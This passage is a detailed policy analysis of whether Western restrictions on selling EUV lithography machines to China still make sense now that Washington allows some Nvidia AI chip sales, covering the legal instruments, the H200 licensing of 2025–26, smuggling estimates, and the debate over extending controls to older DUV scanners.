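# Whether restricting EUV lithography machines still makes strategic sense if restricting AI chips does not

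## The machines, the chips and the rules on each

The United States and several of its allies restrict China's access to both the finished chips it wants for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. Companies install AI chips by the thousand to train and run AI models. The restrictions on machinery apply especially to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Here, "chip controls" means restrictions on selling finished AI chips to China, and "tool controls" means restrictions on selling it chipmaking machines, their parts, software or servicing.

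A single American regulation of October 2022 gave the restrictions on AI chips and EUV machines their present form, and both became tighter over the next two years or so. In 2025, the Trump administration reopened the Chinese market to some chips made by Nvidia, the leading American supplier, but the ban on EUV machines remained unchanged.

### From design to finished chip

Nvidia designs its chips but has no factory to make them, so it hires a contract manufacturer, called a foundry. Nvidia and nearly every other designer of leading-edge chips use TSMC in Taiwan. In China, the telecommunications company Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC, the country's largest foundry, makes them.

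Chip production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The foundry coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine, or scanner, projects one layer of the circuit pattern onto it. Etching machines cut that pattern into the material underneath, deposition machines lay down a new film of metal or insulator, and the wafer goes back to a scanner for the next layer. The sequence takes hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A new factory, or "fab", costs $10 billion to $20 billion, and machinery makes up 70 to 80 percent of that.

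ASML, in the Netherlands, leads in lithography. The big suppliers of etching and deposition machines are Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. No single government has legal control over all of these machines, which is why much of the history below concerns US dealings with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

The industry calls each generation of manufacturing a node, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The number is a label, not a measurement, but a lower one means more transistors in the same area and usually more computing per watt. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), illustrates the gap between SMIC and TSMC by comparing the 7 nm processor that SMIC made for a Huawei phone in 2023 with TSMC's 3 nm. After the last layer, the foundry cuts the wafer into separate pieces of silicon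 called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work, and a fab with a poor yield needs many more wafers, and more machine time, to make the same number of chips.

An AI chip combines a processor die with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. In the last step, packaging, the manufacturer mounts the processor and memory on a densely wired base, and TSMC leads here too. EUV machines are used to make memory as well as processors. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes growing use of EUV by makers of DRAM, the kind of memory used in HBM stacks.

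### EUV and immersion DUV scanners

Two generations of scanner matter here. The older one uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light from a laser, at a wavelength of 193 nm, and focuses it onto the wafer with glass lenses. The best version, immersion DUV, sharpens the image with a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML sells most of these machines and Nikon of Japan sells the rest, for under $100 million each. Simpler "dry" DUV scanners, which don't use water, print the coarser layers.

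EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass both absorb light at this wavelength, so the machine steers it through a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. No ordinary laser emits EUV light, so the machine fires a powerful laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, turning them into a hot plasma that does. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, reports that each machine has more than 100,000 parts and mirrors so smooth that, at the size of Germany, their largest bump would be less than a millimetre high. One German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, supplies all of ASML's optics. ASML told its shareholders that it would effectively be unable to do business without this supplier.

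Fedasiuk and Torres put the price of an EUV machine at $250 million, and IAPS puts it at nearly $400 million. The figures are compatible because ASML sells both a standard EUV line and a newer line with larger optics, which accounts for the higher price. ASML expects the newer line to enter mass production in 2027.

The main advantage of EUV for a chipmaker is a simpler process. An EUV machine can print in one exposure a layer for which an immersion DUV scanner needs several, a workaround known as multi-patterning. ASML says that single exposure means fewer process steps and a better yield. It has an interest in saying so because it sells the machines, but the large chipmakers outside China have all bought them. DUV scanners still print most layers, even on chips whose most delicate layers need EUV, so an embargo on EUV alone leaves China with access to a lot of useful equipment.

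### The legal instruments

These restrictions usually require exporters to get a licence, and hardly any are outright bans. Their effect therefore depends on how the government treats applications. It almost always refuses them under a "presumption of denial" but may approve them under "case-by-case review". In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

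BIS can require an export license for specific items. It keeps a list of goods defined by technical parameters, which includes EUV scanners, advanced etching and deposition machines, and processors above a certain computing performance. A company can escape the rule by redesigning its product to fall just under the parameters, as Nvidia did twice.

The licence requirement can also depend on the buyer. The Entity List names companies to which nobody may ship American goods without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. A listed company can get around this by buying through an affiliate with a different name. IAPS reports that Huawei has used large networks of related companies to obtain immersion scanners. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the listings to any firm at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended it within weeks as part of a trade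 agreement with China. The suspension now runs to January 10, 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

End-use rules depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. Even an unlisted machine needs a licence if the exporter knows that it will help make advanced chips in China, which for processors means roughly the 16/14 nm node and below. A related rule requires American citizens and residents to get permission before supporting fabs that make such chips. ASML notes that this applies even when the machine has no American origin, so the rule covers its field engineers who are American citizens or residents.

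The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In IAPS's example, a Japanese firm needs a licence from BIS to ship a machine to China if it built the machine with American tools, software or chips. BIS aimed an early version at Huawei in 2020. TSMC's fabs run on American equipment, so TSMC had to stop making Huawei's chips, and Huawei turned to SMIC. Practically every advanced fab uses some American equipment, so the rule could apply very widely. Allied governments resent it more than any other instrument because it overrides their decisions about their own companies.

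Those governments could in principle act together through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a body of more than forty states that has coordinated export lists since 1996. But Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block changes. The Netherlands and Japan have written national lists instead. In November 2025 the European Union copied some of the Dutch entries into its own list, so the licence requirement for those items now applies in every member state.

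### How the two controls developed

The EUV restriction came more than three years before the chip restrictions. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of the machines to China. Fedasiuk and Torres write that none has gone there since. Reuters goes further, reporting in *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, carried by XM, that the Dutch have never let ASML ship one to a Chinese customer.

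In October 2022 the Biden administration covered chips and the machines that make them in one rule. It restricted processors that exceeded set limits on both computing performance and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links. The rule also covered a wide range of chipmaking equipment, the end uses described above and the work of Americans in Chinese fabs.

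An American rule alone would have shifted business to ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, but the Dutch and Japanese governments adopted their own rules in 2023. Japan's took effect in July and required licences for 23 kinds of equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Dutch rule took effect in September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i and later models.

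BIS tightened the rules on both chips and machines again on October 17, 2023. It dropped the limit on link speed and judged chips by performance, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 for China. BIS also restricted two mid-range immersion scanners that the Dutch had not, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. American law normally exempts a foreign product if US parts make up only a small share of its value. BIS set that allowance at zero for these scanners when the destination was an advanced fab, so a single American part was enough to bring them under US rules. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (January 1, 2024) describes the effect as limited to a small number of advanced production sites. It also discloses that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two newer models, the NXT:2050i and 2100i.

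The American move was unpopular in the Netherlands, where members of parliament asked what it meant for Dutch sovereignty and ASML had to satisfy two licensing systems. The zero allowance, however, does not apply where the exporting country controls the machine itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government used this exemption to take over the licensing of the 1970i and 1980i. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) calls this a technical change with no expected effect on its finances, and Export Compliance Daily (2024) quoted a statement that the requirement concerned only a small part of the affected companies' products. This suggests that the Dutch did not intend to refuse all licences, since ASML could hardly have told investors that its outlook was unchanged if they had.

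The last big joint tightening came in December 2024, when BIS imposed controls on HBM, added more types of machine and about 140 companies to its lists, and wrote new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. ICLE quotes the analyst Gregory Allen's judgement that these rules could capture "all of the SME [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] made by any company on Earth". But BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. The Dutch added certain measuring and inspection machines to their list in January 2025.

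In April 2025 the second Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It reversed that decision in July (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which belongs to the Hopper generation, one behind the newest, Blackwell. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, so allowing its sale was a much larger concession than the July reversal.

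The licensing rule followed on January 13, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and comparable chips with case-by-case review, on conditions that Tang and Tran set out:

- Shipments to China may not exceed half of the volume that goes to American users, and they may not delay American orders.
- The seller must identify the final users, including anyone who will rent the chips remotely.
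- The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff.

Washington's approval led to little trade at first. Beijing let in only some imports, and reportedly tied some approvals to purchases of Chinese chips. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, but had stopped shipping them by November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

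Washington has also tightened some chip controls. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 restricts Chinese companies' ability to get around them by renting restricted chips in data centres outside China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies computing power above a set threshold, equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. The same rule formally rescinded most of a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Biden administration issued in its last days and its successor never enforced.

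### What China could still buy in late 2026

The tool controls saw no comparable reversals. By late 2026 they sorted ASML's machines as follows.

| Machine | Licence rule | Position of Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners, all models | Dutch licence | No buyer in China has received one |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:2000i and later | Dutch licence since September 2023 | ASML told customers not to expect deliveries from 2024 |
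| Immersion DUV, NXT:1970i and 1980i | Dutch licence since September 2024 (US licence for some fabs from October 2023) | Open to most chipmakers, closed to advanced fabs |
| Certain measuring and inspection machines | Dutch licence since January 2025 | Only with a licence |
| Dry DUV scanners | None for the machine type as such | Open, apart from listed companies and advanced fabs |

EUV is the only kind of scanner that nobody in China can get. Fedasiuk and Torres write that immersion DUV scanners remain legal to sell to most Chinese buyers, which is true of the 1970i and 1980i but overstates how freely the newer models can be sold. Similarly, advanced etching and deposition machines need a licence, while the rest can be sold without one to buyers not covered by any list or end-use rule.

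Customers in China accounted for 36.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2024 and 29.1 percent in 2025. The 2025 share was worth about €9.5 billion, none of it from new EUV machines. ASML expects the share to be about 20 percent in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would threaten these permitted sales by barring ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026).

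### Two controls, two premises

Chip controls deny Chinese developers computing power now, which justifies the lost sales and diplomatic friction only if the next few years of AI matter a great deal. In ICLE's framing, if transformative AI arrives within two or three years, the controls limit how much of it China can run. If it takes ten or more, China will probably have its own chips by then, and the main result will have been lost revenue for Nvidia and a stronger Chinese industry.

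The tool controls rest on the engineering premise that China cannot soon build the machines it lacks and cannot make enough good chips without them. An AI chip does useful work for some years until better ones displace it, whereas about 95 percent of the systems that ASML has sold in the past three decades are still in use. A scanner also adds the capacity to keep producing computing power, while a chip adds only a fixed amount.

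A person can therefore doubt the first premise and accept the second, as does Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. According to ICLE, Thompson would end the controls on finished chips and strengthen those on chipmaking equipment, because he thinks SMIC is unlikely to progress further until a Chinese supplier develops EUV. The two policies also support each other, because China has more reason to keep buying chips if it cannot make them.

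Some doubts about chip controls also apply to machine controls, though. If foreign restrictions push China to replace foreign goods with its own (localization), they should do so for scanners at least as much as for processors. And a limit on what SMIC can produce hurts China less the more Nvidia hardware it can import. If the case for chip controls fails, the case for tool controls may or may not fail with it. The open question is whether the effect on Chinese chipmaking alone justifies withholding the machines from a country that may buy some of the chips.

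## Whether to control the machines and sell the chips

Ben Thompson set out his proposal in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* in February 2025, shortly after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released models that rivalled American ones. He wanted Washington to tighten controls on chipmaking tools, but to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let TSMC make Huawei's chips again. Washington has since loosened its chip controls, but far less than he proposed.

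### The case for separating them

Thompson's argument about chips is largely about Huawei. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own software, which has become the standard way to build AI models. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips because of the ban has to get its models running on Huawei's Ascend chips instead, and its work makes Ascend a more practical choice for the next company. If ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek could buy the best chips, they would have much less reason to do that work. If Huawei could have TSMC make its chips, it would send less work to SMIC and feel less urgency about improving it.

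Thompson admits that this would "unleash China in terms of AI", which the chip controls were meant to prevent. He replies that DeepSeek's success had already raised doubts about how far anyone could cut China off.

Thompson thinks the existing policy on machines was too weak. SMIC makes Huawei's 7 nm chips almost entirely with Western equipment. He wrote that the tool controls had "mostly been a failure" because China was a big customer and the rules had generous loopholes. He would close those loopholes, though he accepts that this would help Chinese toolmakers in the long run and leave Western ones with less money for research. As part of his remedy, he wants the American government to subsidise new fabs for older kinds of chip, which would replace some of the lost orders.

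Both halves of Thompson's position aim to keep China dependent on advanced chips from abroad, particularly from Taiwan, because he thinks this makes an attack on the island less likely. Selling chips encourages the dependence, and withholding machines stops China from escaping it. Someone who wants China to have as little computing power as possible has a different aim and will judge the same sale differently.

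When President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200, Thompson called it a good decision and a return to longstanding American policy, according to the summary of his piece on Stratechery. *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025), an article for the news site Semafor, quotes the piece at length. Thompson wrote that for decades the United States had used a "Sliding Scale" that kept American firms dominant at the leading edge, gave other countries no reason to develop alternatives, and let American firms earn the revenue that pays for research. He described the policy of 2025 as a "messy middle" that was hurting Nvidia without stopping Huawei from building systems that could train large language models, if inefficiently. The sliding scale is more cautious than his February proposal because it holds back the newest chips.

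The Trump administration arrived at a similar combination, allowing H200 sales while keeping the EUV ban. Its reasons for selling the chips resemble Thompson's. Officials told Albergotti they wanted approved Chinese buyers to stay about 18 months behind the state of the art, "hooked" on American technology and less inclined to build their own. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports, citing a person familiar with the deliberations, that Trump also thought the risk was low because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. Officials considered options ranging from selling no AI chips to selling enough to overwhelm Huawei in its home market.

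Officials also told Albergotti that the number of H200s going to China would be too small to make Chinese companies serious competitors abroad. That conflicts with the hope of keeping those companies dependent on American chips, because if there are too few chips to help Alibaba sell AI services overseas, there are probably too few to keep its engineers from learning to use Huawei's. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), the real decision is how many chips to sell, and selling China millions of them could upend the AI race.

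### Doubts about chip controls, applied to EUV machines

Smuggling is the most obvious reason to doubt chip controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of the evidence comes from customs data. Taiwan records where it ships each server, while China records where each server was made. A server made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's data as an import from Taiwan, but in Taiwan's data as an export to Malaysia. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

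Nanos and colleagues argue that the shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia are too expensive to be ordinary servers, which are legal to sell and could otherwise explain much of that gap. The shipments work out at $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, and Nanos and colleagues put the value at about $11 billion or more in 2026. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, because customs figures can't identify the chip inside a server. American prosecutors and regulators are also pursuing specific cases. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told Congress that he does not believe Megaspeed diverted any (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*).

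EUV machines are far harder to smuggle than AI chips. ASML knows every buyer, and the machines are too large to hide in a reseller's warehouse. They also need ASML's engineers to install them and ASML's parts to keep them running, so a stolen one would soon stop working. The best evidence is that none has reached China since 2019. Front companies did help Huawei obtain immersion scanners, as IAPS reported, but ASML was allowed to sell those to other buyers in China. No Chinese buyer is permitted to have an EUV machine, so Huawei can't obtain one through a permitted buyer.

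Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power abroad. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre even in the United States and use it from China. The rule of November 2026 makes renting harder. It also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster. Washington can close these routes, but each time it has to regulate trade with more countries that are not its target.

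Ordering chips from a foreign foundry that owns a lithography machine is the equivalent of renting the machine. TSMC could print Huawei's designs on its EUV scanners, and Thompson would allow this. American rules currently restrict it, and the November rule narrowed the grounds on which a foundry may treat an unapproved designer's advanced chip as exempt. Only a few companies run EUV machines, so their orders are easier to police than thousands of data centres. Thompson's plan would give China chips made on EUV machines, but not the machines or the experience of running them, and TSMC could stop supplying the chips at any time.

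Another objection to export controls is lost revenue. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from a Washington think tank, argues that American chipmakers should be free to earn revenue in China and reinvest it in research, and that the government should not take a cut. The $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in one quarter of 2026 would buy nearly ten standard EUV machines. ASML would no doubt sell China dozens of EUV machines if it could, so the ban costs it billions too. But it has never had that income, and it does a lot of business in China without it. The objection is stronger against a ban on the older machines, which already earn ASML money in China.

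The worry about software barely applies to EUV machines. ITIF points out that switching chip platforms is slow and expensive, so developers who leave CUDA may never return. Fabs also face switching costs. As Thompson notes in a different context, engineers fit the equipment and chemicals to a particular production line, and a foundry that rebuilt its line around Chinese scanners might well stay with them. But no Chinese fab has a line built around EUV, so the ban can't drive one away from it.

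One doubt about the chip ban, that it gives Chinese suppliers a protected market, applies fully to the EUV ban too. Because Nvidia can't sell its best chips in China, Huawei has customers that it might otherwise lose. Because ASML can't sell EUV machines to SMIC, the first Chinese company to make a working one will have a guaranteed buyer, even if the machine is poor. But Huawei already has chips to sell and improve, while no Chinese firm yet sells an EUV machine.

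China can also retaliate against either control, most painfully by restricting exports of rare earths. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* suggests that Congress could lower this risk by writing the limits into law, since the president could then tell Beijing that he had no power to lift them.

### One scanner against one shipment

An EUV scanner keeps producing chips, while a shipment of chips is a fixed quantity. A rough calculation shows how much this difference matters. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each has one large processor die, so the calculation estimates how long one scanner would take to help print 600,000 of those dies.

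Only the size of the shipment comes from reporting. The scanner figures are all round assumptions, meant to be the right order of magnitude for a 5 nm-class process. An "exposure" here means printing one layer on one wafer.

| | Middling case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per hour, averaged over the year with stoppages | 100 | 60 |
| Exposures per year (8,760 hours) | 876,000 | 525,600 |
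| Layers on each wafer that need EUV | 15 | 20 |
| Wafers per year | 58,400 | 26,280 |
| Whole dies per wafer, at about 800 mm² each | 60 | 60 |
| Yield | 50% | 20% |
| Working dies per year | 1.75 million | 315,000 |

The scanner's output passes the Hong Kong shipment in about four months in the middling case and just under two years in the pessimistic case. Even if each Chinese die did only half the work of an H200, the scanner would still be ahead within a year in the middling case. After ten years at that rate, it would have contributed to more than 17 million dies, while most of the H200s would be obsolete.

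The calculation overstates the scanner's value because it assumes that everything else is in place. The scanner needs a complete fab and engineers who know how to run an EUV process, which SMIC's don't yet. Some of its output would also replace chips that SMIC can already make with multi-patterning. The biggest omission is memory. An H200 comes packaged with its HBM, but a scanner used for processors yields only bare dies. If China had no spare HBM, the first 600,000 dies from the scanner would add nothing to the country's computing power, while 600,000 H200s could be running models within months.

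The comparison also assumes a single sale. If Washington allowed 600,000 H200s every year, China would receive the equivalent of a third of a scanner in the middling case and nearly two scanners in the pessimistic case, with the memory included. That is still a smaller concession than a fleet of EUV machines, because Washington could stop the sales and the chips would age. But regular chip sales are closer to a sale of machines than the usual contrast between a product and a factory implies.

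### The case that each control needs the other

The economics writer Noah Smith also distinguishes between the two controls but reaches the opposite conclusion about chips. In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, Smith (2026) observes that hardly anyone argues for selling China EUV machines and that the dispute is entirely about chips. He adds that this dispute exists only because of the "stunning success" of the equipment controls. If SMIC could make good AI chips in large numbers, Chinese companies would have little need for Nvidia's, and Washington would have little to withhold.

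Smith was commenting on an interview that Jensen Huang gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. Huang said that China already had all the computing it needed to train a leading model, because it could wire together more of its older chips. Smith doubts this, and asks why AI companies would then pay so much for Nvidia's chips and why China would want them. He also points out that Huang described Chinese researchers as "limited in compute" in the same conversation. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in claiming both that China has plenty of computing and that it should be able to buy more, and the two claims can't both be given much weight.

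An essay from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis explains why selling chips to China undoes the effect of the tool controls. Besides being short of lithography machines, China can't yet produce enough HBM or do enough advanced packaging to make AI chips at the American pace, and its processors are expensive to produce. By the essay's estimates, SMIC's 5 nm-class process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with about a third of the yield. Buying finished Nvidia chips lets China get around all of these shortages and obtain the kind of chips that the tool controls keep it from producing.

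The essay also answers the defence that the H200 is a generation old. A company needs the newest chips most when it trains a frontier model. It mainly needs a large number of decent chips to serve that model to millions of customers, and Chinese companies seem to be short of them. Zhipu AI, which released its GLM 4.7 model in December 2025, had to limit new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 percent of the previous daily number after demand overwhelmed its servers. DeepSeek's service often slows down or fails. The essay overstates this evidence, because a popular product can overwhelm its servers even in a country with no export controls, but the evidence still suggests that extra H200s would go straight into use.

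This shortage is a serious problem for the plan to slow Huawei down. Selling a company an Nvidia chip takes a sale from Huawei only if the company buys it instead of an Ascend. When chips are scarce, the company buys every Ascend it can get and H200s as well, so Huawei still sells its whole output. The Asia Society essay also argues that H200s in China would free Huawei's chips for export, so American sales would help Huawei compete abroad.

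The Carnegie Endowment quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, calling the H200 decision "a transformational moment for U.S. technology policy". Rush Doshi, formerly of the National Security Council, warned that American hardware could be decisive when added to China's strengths in engineering and electricity generation.

### A dilemma, and the answer to it

These arguments create a dilemma for anyone who wants to control machines and sell chips. If China can't make enough good AI chips, every imported one adds to its computing power, and the sales undo what the tool controls achieved. If it can, imports do little harm, but the tool controls have failed and are costing ASML and its allies money for nothing.

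Thompson's side has a good answer to the first half, which is that the number of chips China can import matters. In a hypothetical example, Chinese companies want 3 million AI chips a year, and China can make 1 million with the tool controls or 2 million without them.

If Washington allows China to import 500,000 chips, China ends up with 1.5 million chips under the tool controls and 2.5 million without them. If it allows none, the totals are 1 million and 2 million. The tool controls reduce China's total by 1 million chips in both cases, so selling the chips helps China without making the tool controls any less effective.

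If imports are unlimited, however, Chinese companies buy whatever they lack, and the total is 3 million with or without the tool controls. The controls then affect only who makes the chips. The claim that tool controls are pointless without chip controls therefore holds only if sales are unlimited, and the H200 policy limits them through licences and a cap on volume. Thompson's original proposal set no limit, but he wanted China to depend on foreign chips, and the tool controls would still ensure that.

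Dependence also gives his side an answer to the second half. "Enough good chips" is a matter of degree, and the tool controls can hold Chinese production well below demand without stopping it. As long as they do, the United States can sell chips and keep the power to stop. If China had its own EUV machines, a threat to end sales would mean little. On this view, the critics are right that the controls are linked but have the link backwards, because withholding machines makes it safe to sell chips by keeping China from using the time it gains to become independent.

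This argument has two weak points. A threat to stop selling has to be believable, and Washington dropped its ban on the H20 within months. Stopping future sales also would not disable chips already delivered, which may run for years. If the next few years of AI are the ones that matter, China will have made use of the chips before the threat is of any use. Someone who expects powerful AI soon should therefore side with Smith and the Asia Society essay even after accepting the arithmetic, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades has more reason to accept Thompson's trade, in which China gains computing power now and stays dependent later.

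### China's own debate over the H200

The plan also requires China to accept the chips, and Chinese opinion was divided from the start. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy*, a survey of official media and policy commentary, describes a choice between buying H200s to speed up AI now and refusing them to protect China's long-term independence. ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale* translates some of the arguments. The commentator Wu Zihao thought the sales might not hurt Chinese chips in the short term but would in the long run, because dependence on Nvidia's software might become impossible to reverse. The American argument for selling the chips relies on the same dependence. A reply in the same collection stressed the benefits to start-ups such as DeepSeek, which could use H200s to train models faster and relieve their shortage of computing power. It also mentioned the chip's 141 gigabytes of memory, a component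 that Chinese manufacturers struggle to supply.

China's government chose to ration Nvidia's chips. The day after Trump's announcement, regulators were already discussing how to allow only limited access, according to Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025). The head of BIS told Congress that few H200s had arrived by the following July. American licences were not the obstacle, since House committee records show that BIS had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

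In August ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American allowance was thought to be as high as 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Reuters reported that by November several big internet companies had about 10,000 each.

White House officials had read the first signs of this reluctance as support for their theory. If Beijing was limiting imports, they told Albergotti, it must agree that American chips would weaken the incentive to develop Chinese ones. That is a fair inference about what Beijing believes, but it also means the plan can't work unless Beijing lets the chips in. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a note on the earlier decision to sell the H20, had already objected that the hope of keeping China dependent on American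 technology conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

If James describes it correctly, the rule that the chips can be used only outside the mainland is even more awkward for Washington. It lets ByteDance and Tencent use Nvidia's computing power while Huawei keeps its customers at home. China would gain from the sale much as Smith and the Asia Society essay warn, but the United States would get little of the Chinese dependence that Thompson wants in return.

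Beijing's control over imports can also weaken the effect of the tool controls. In the invented example, Washington set the ration, so China had fewer chips when the tool controls reduced its domestic production. If Beijing sets a lower limit, it can raise that limit whenever domestic production disappoints, up to whatever Washington has licensed. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong were a reserve of this kind. The more China can draw on such a reserve, the less computing power it loses to a shortage of machines, so the tool controls need a firm American ceiling on chip sales to have their full effect.

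## Whether the restrictions must reach older machines, parts and repairs

Limiting chip sales does little if Chinese fabs can make up the difference with machines that foreign companies still sell them. In 2024, Chinese fabs bought about 90 immersion DUV scanners from ASML, or 70 percent of the immersion scanners it sold that year. With multi-patterning, those machines can print 7 nm AI processors. Several American analysts therefore support the EUV ban but think Chinese fabs can work around it, and want Washington and its allies to restrict older scanners, parts and repairs as well.

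*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, makes this case. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, made a similar argument in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025). Chris McGuire and Dean Ball also asked for wider controls as witnesses at a House hearing in November 2025. McGuire, the former State Department official who criticised the H200 sales, did so in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), and Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, did so in *Export Control Loopholes* (2025).

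Ball told the subcommittee that China uses ASML's immersion scanners to make every Huawei chip and all of its high-bandwidth memory. On this view, the EUV ban limits how good Chinese chips can be, while the supply of these older scanners has more effect on how many China can make. CNAS argues that quantity can partly make up for quality, because a country building power stations quickly can run many inefficient chips. Fedasiuk and Torres expect the existing scanners to be enough to make the 1.6 million processor dies that Huawei wanted in 2026.

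### What China bought in 2024

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate the figure of 90 scanners from ASML's shipments. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, including 129 immersion scanners, and they apply China's 70 percent share to the 129. They value the 90 machines at $5 billion to $7 billion and think most belong to the NXT:1980 series. McGuire takes the same total from a congressional investigation and compares it with 15 to 20 machines a year in 2021 and 2022.

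China stocked up on other equipment too. Its chipmakers spent $38 billion with the five largest foreign suppliers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to CNAS. Some of that money came from companies that American firms could not supply. McGuire cites the congressional finding that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from those companies more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by half.

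The surge doesn't show that the scanners were used to make AI chips. The same machine can print 28 nm chips for cars and appliances, and China was quickly building factories for those. By McGuire's figures, almost 60 percent of the fabs for older chips that opened worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China. Chinese companies also had good reason to order early because more restrictions were clearly coming. McGuire says the scanners "almost certainly" went mainly to China's leading chipmakers. That is plausible, but it is inferred from who was buying, and those companies also make ordinary chips. The stronger argument is that a fab can switch a scanner from one kind of chip to the other after delivery.

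### Five gaps in the rules

The Entity List restricts buyers by name, so it misses affiliates that BIS has not added to it. McGuire's examples to the subcommittee included unlisted fabs with ties to Huawei, some across the street from listed ones. He also named several SMIC subsidiaries that are on the list but face looser licensing rules than their parent. CXMT, a Chinese maker of DRAM, was not on the list. In 2025, BIS suspended the rule that would have covered majority-owned affiliates.

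Another gap is that the restrictions rely on the buyer's stated purpose. The Dutch government allows ASML to sell the NXT:1980i to certain Chinese firms for older chips, and Ball says that the buyers then stockpile the machines or divert them to more advanced production. McGuire says that evidence points to more advanced work at new SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that are nominally for 28 nm chips, but his testimony doesn't present that evidence. Fedasiuk and Torres cite a 28 nm scanner that SMIC has tested for 7 nm production. This seems to be the Chinese-built scanner that CNAS also mentions. If so, the example shows what such a machine might do but isn't evidence that exported machines are being diverted.

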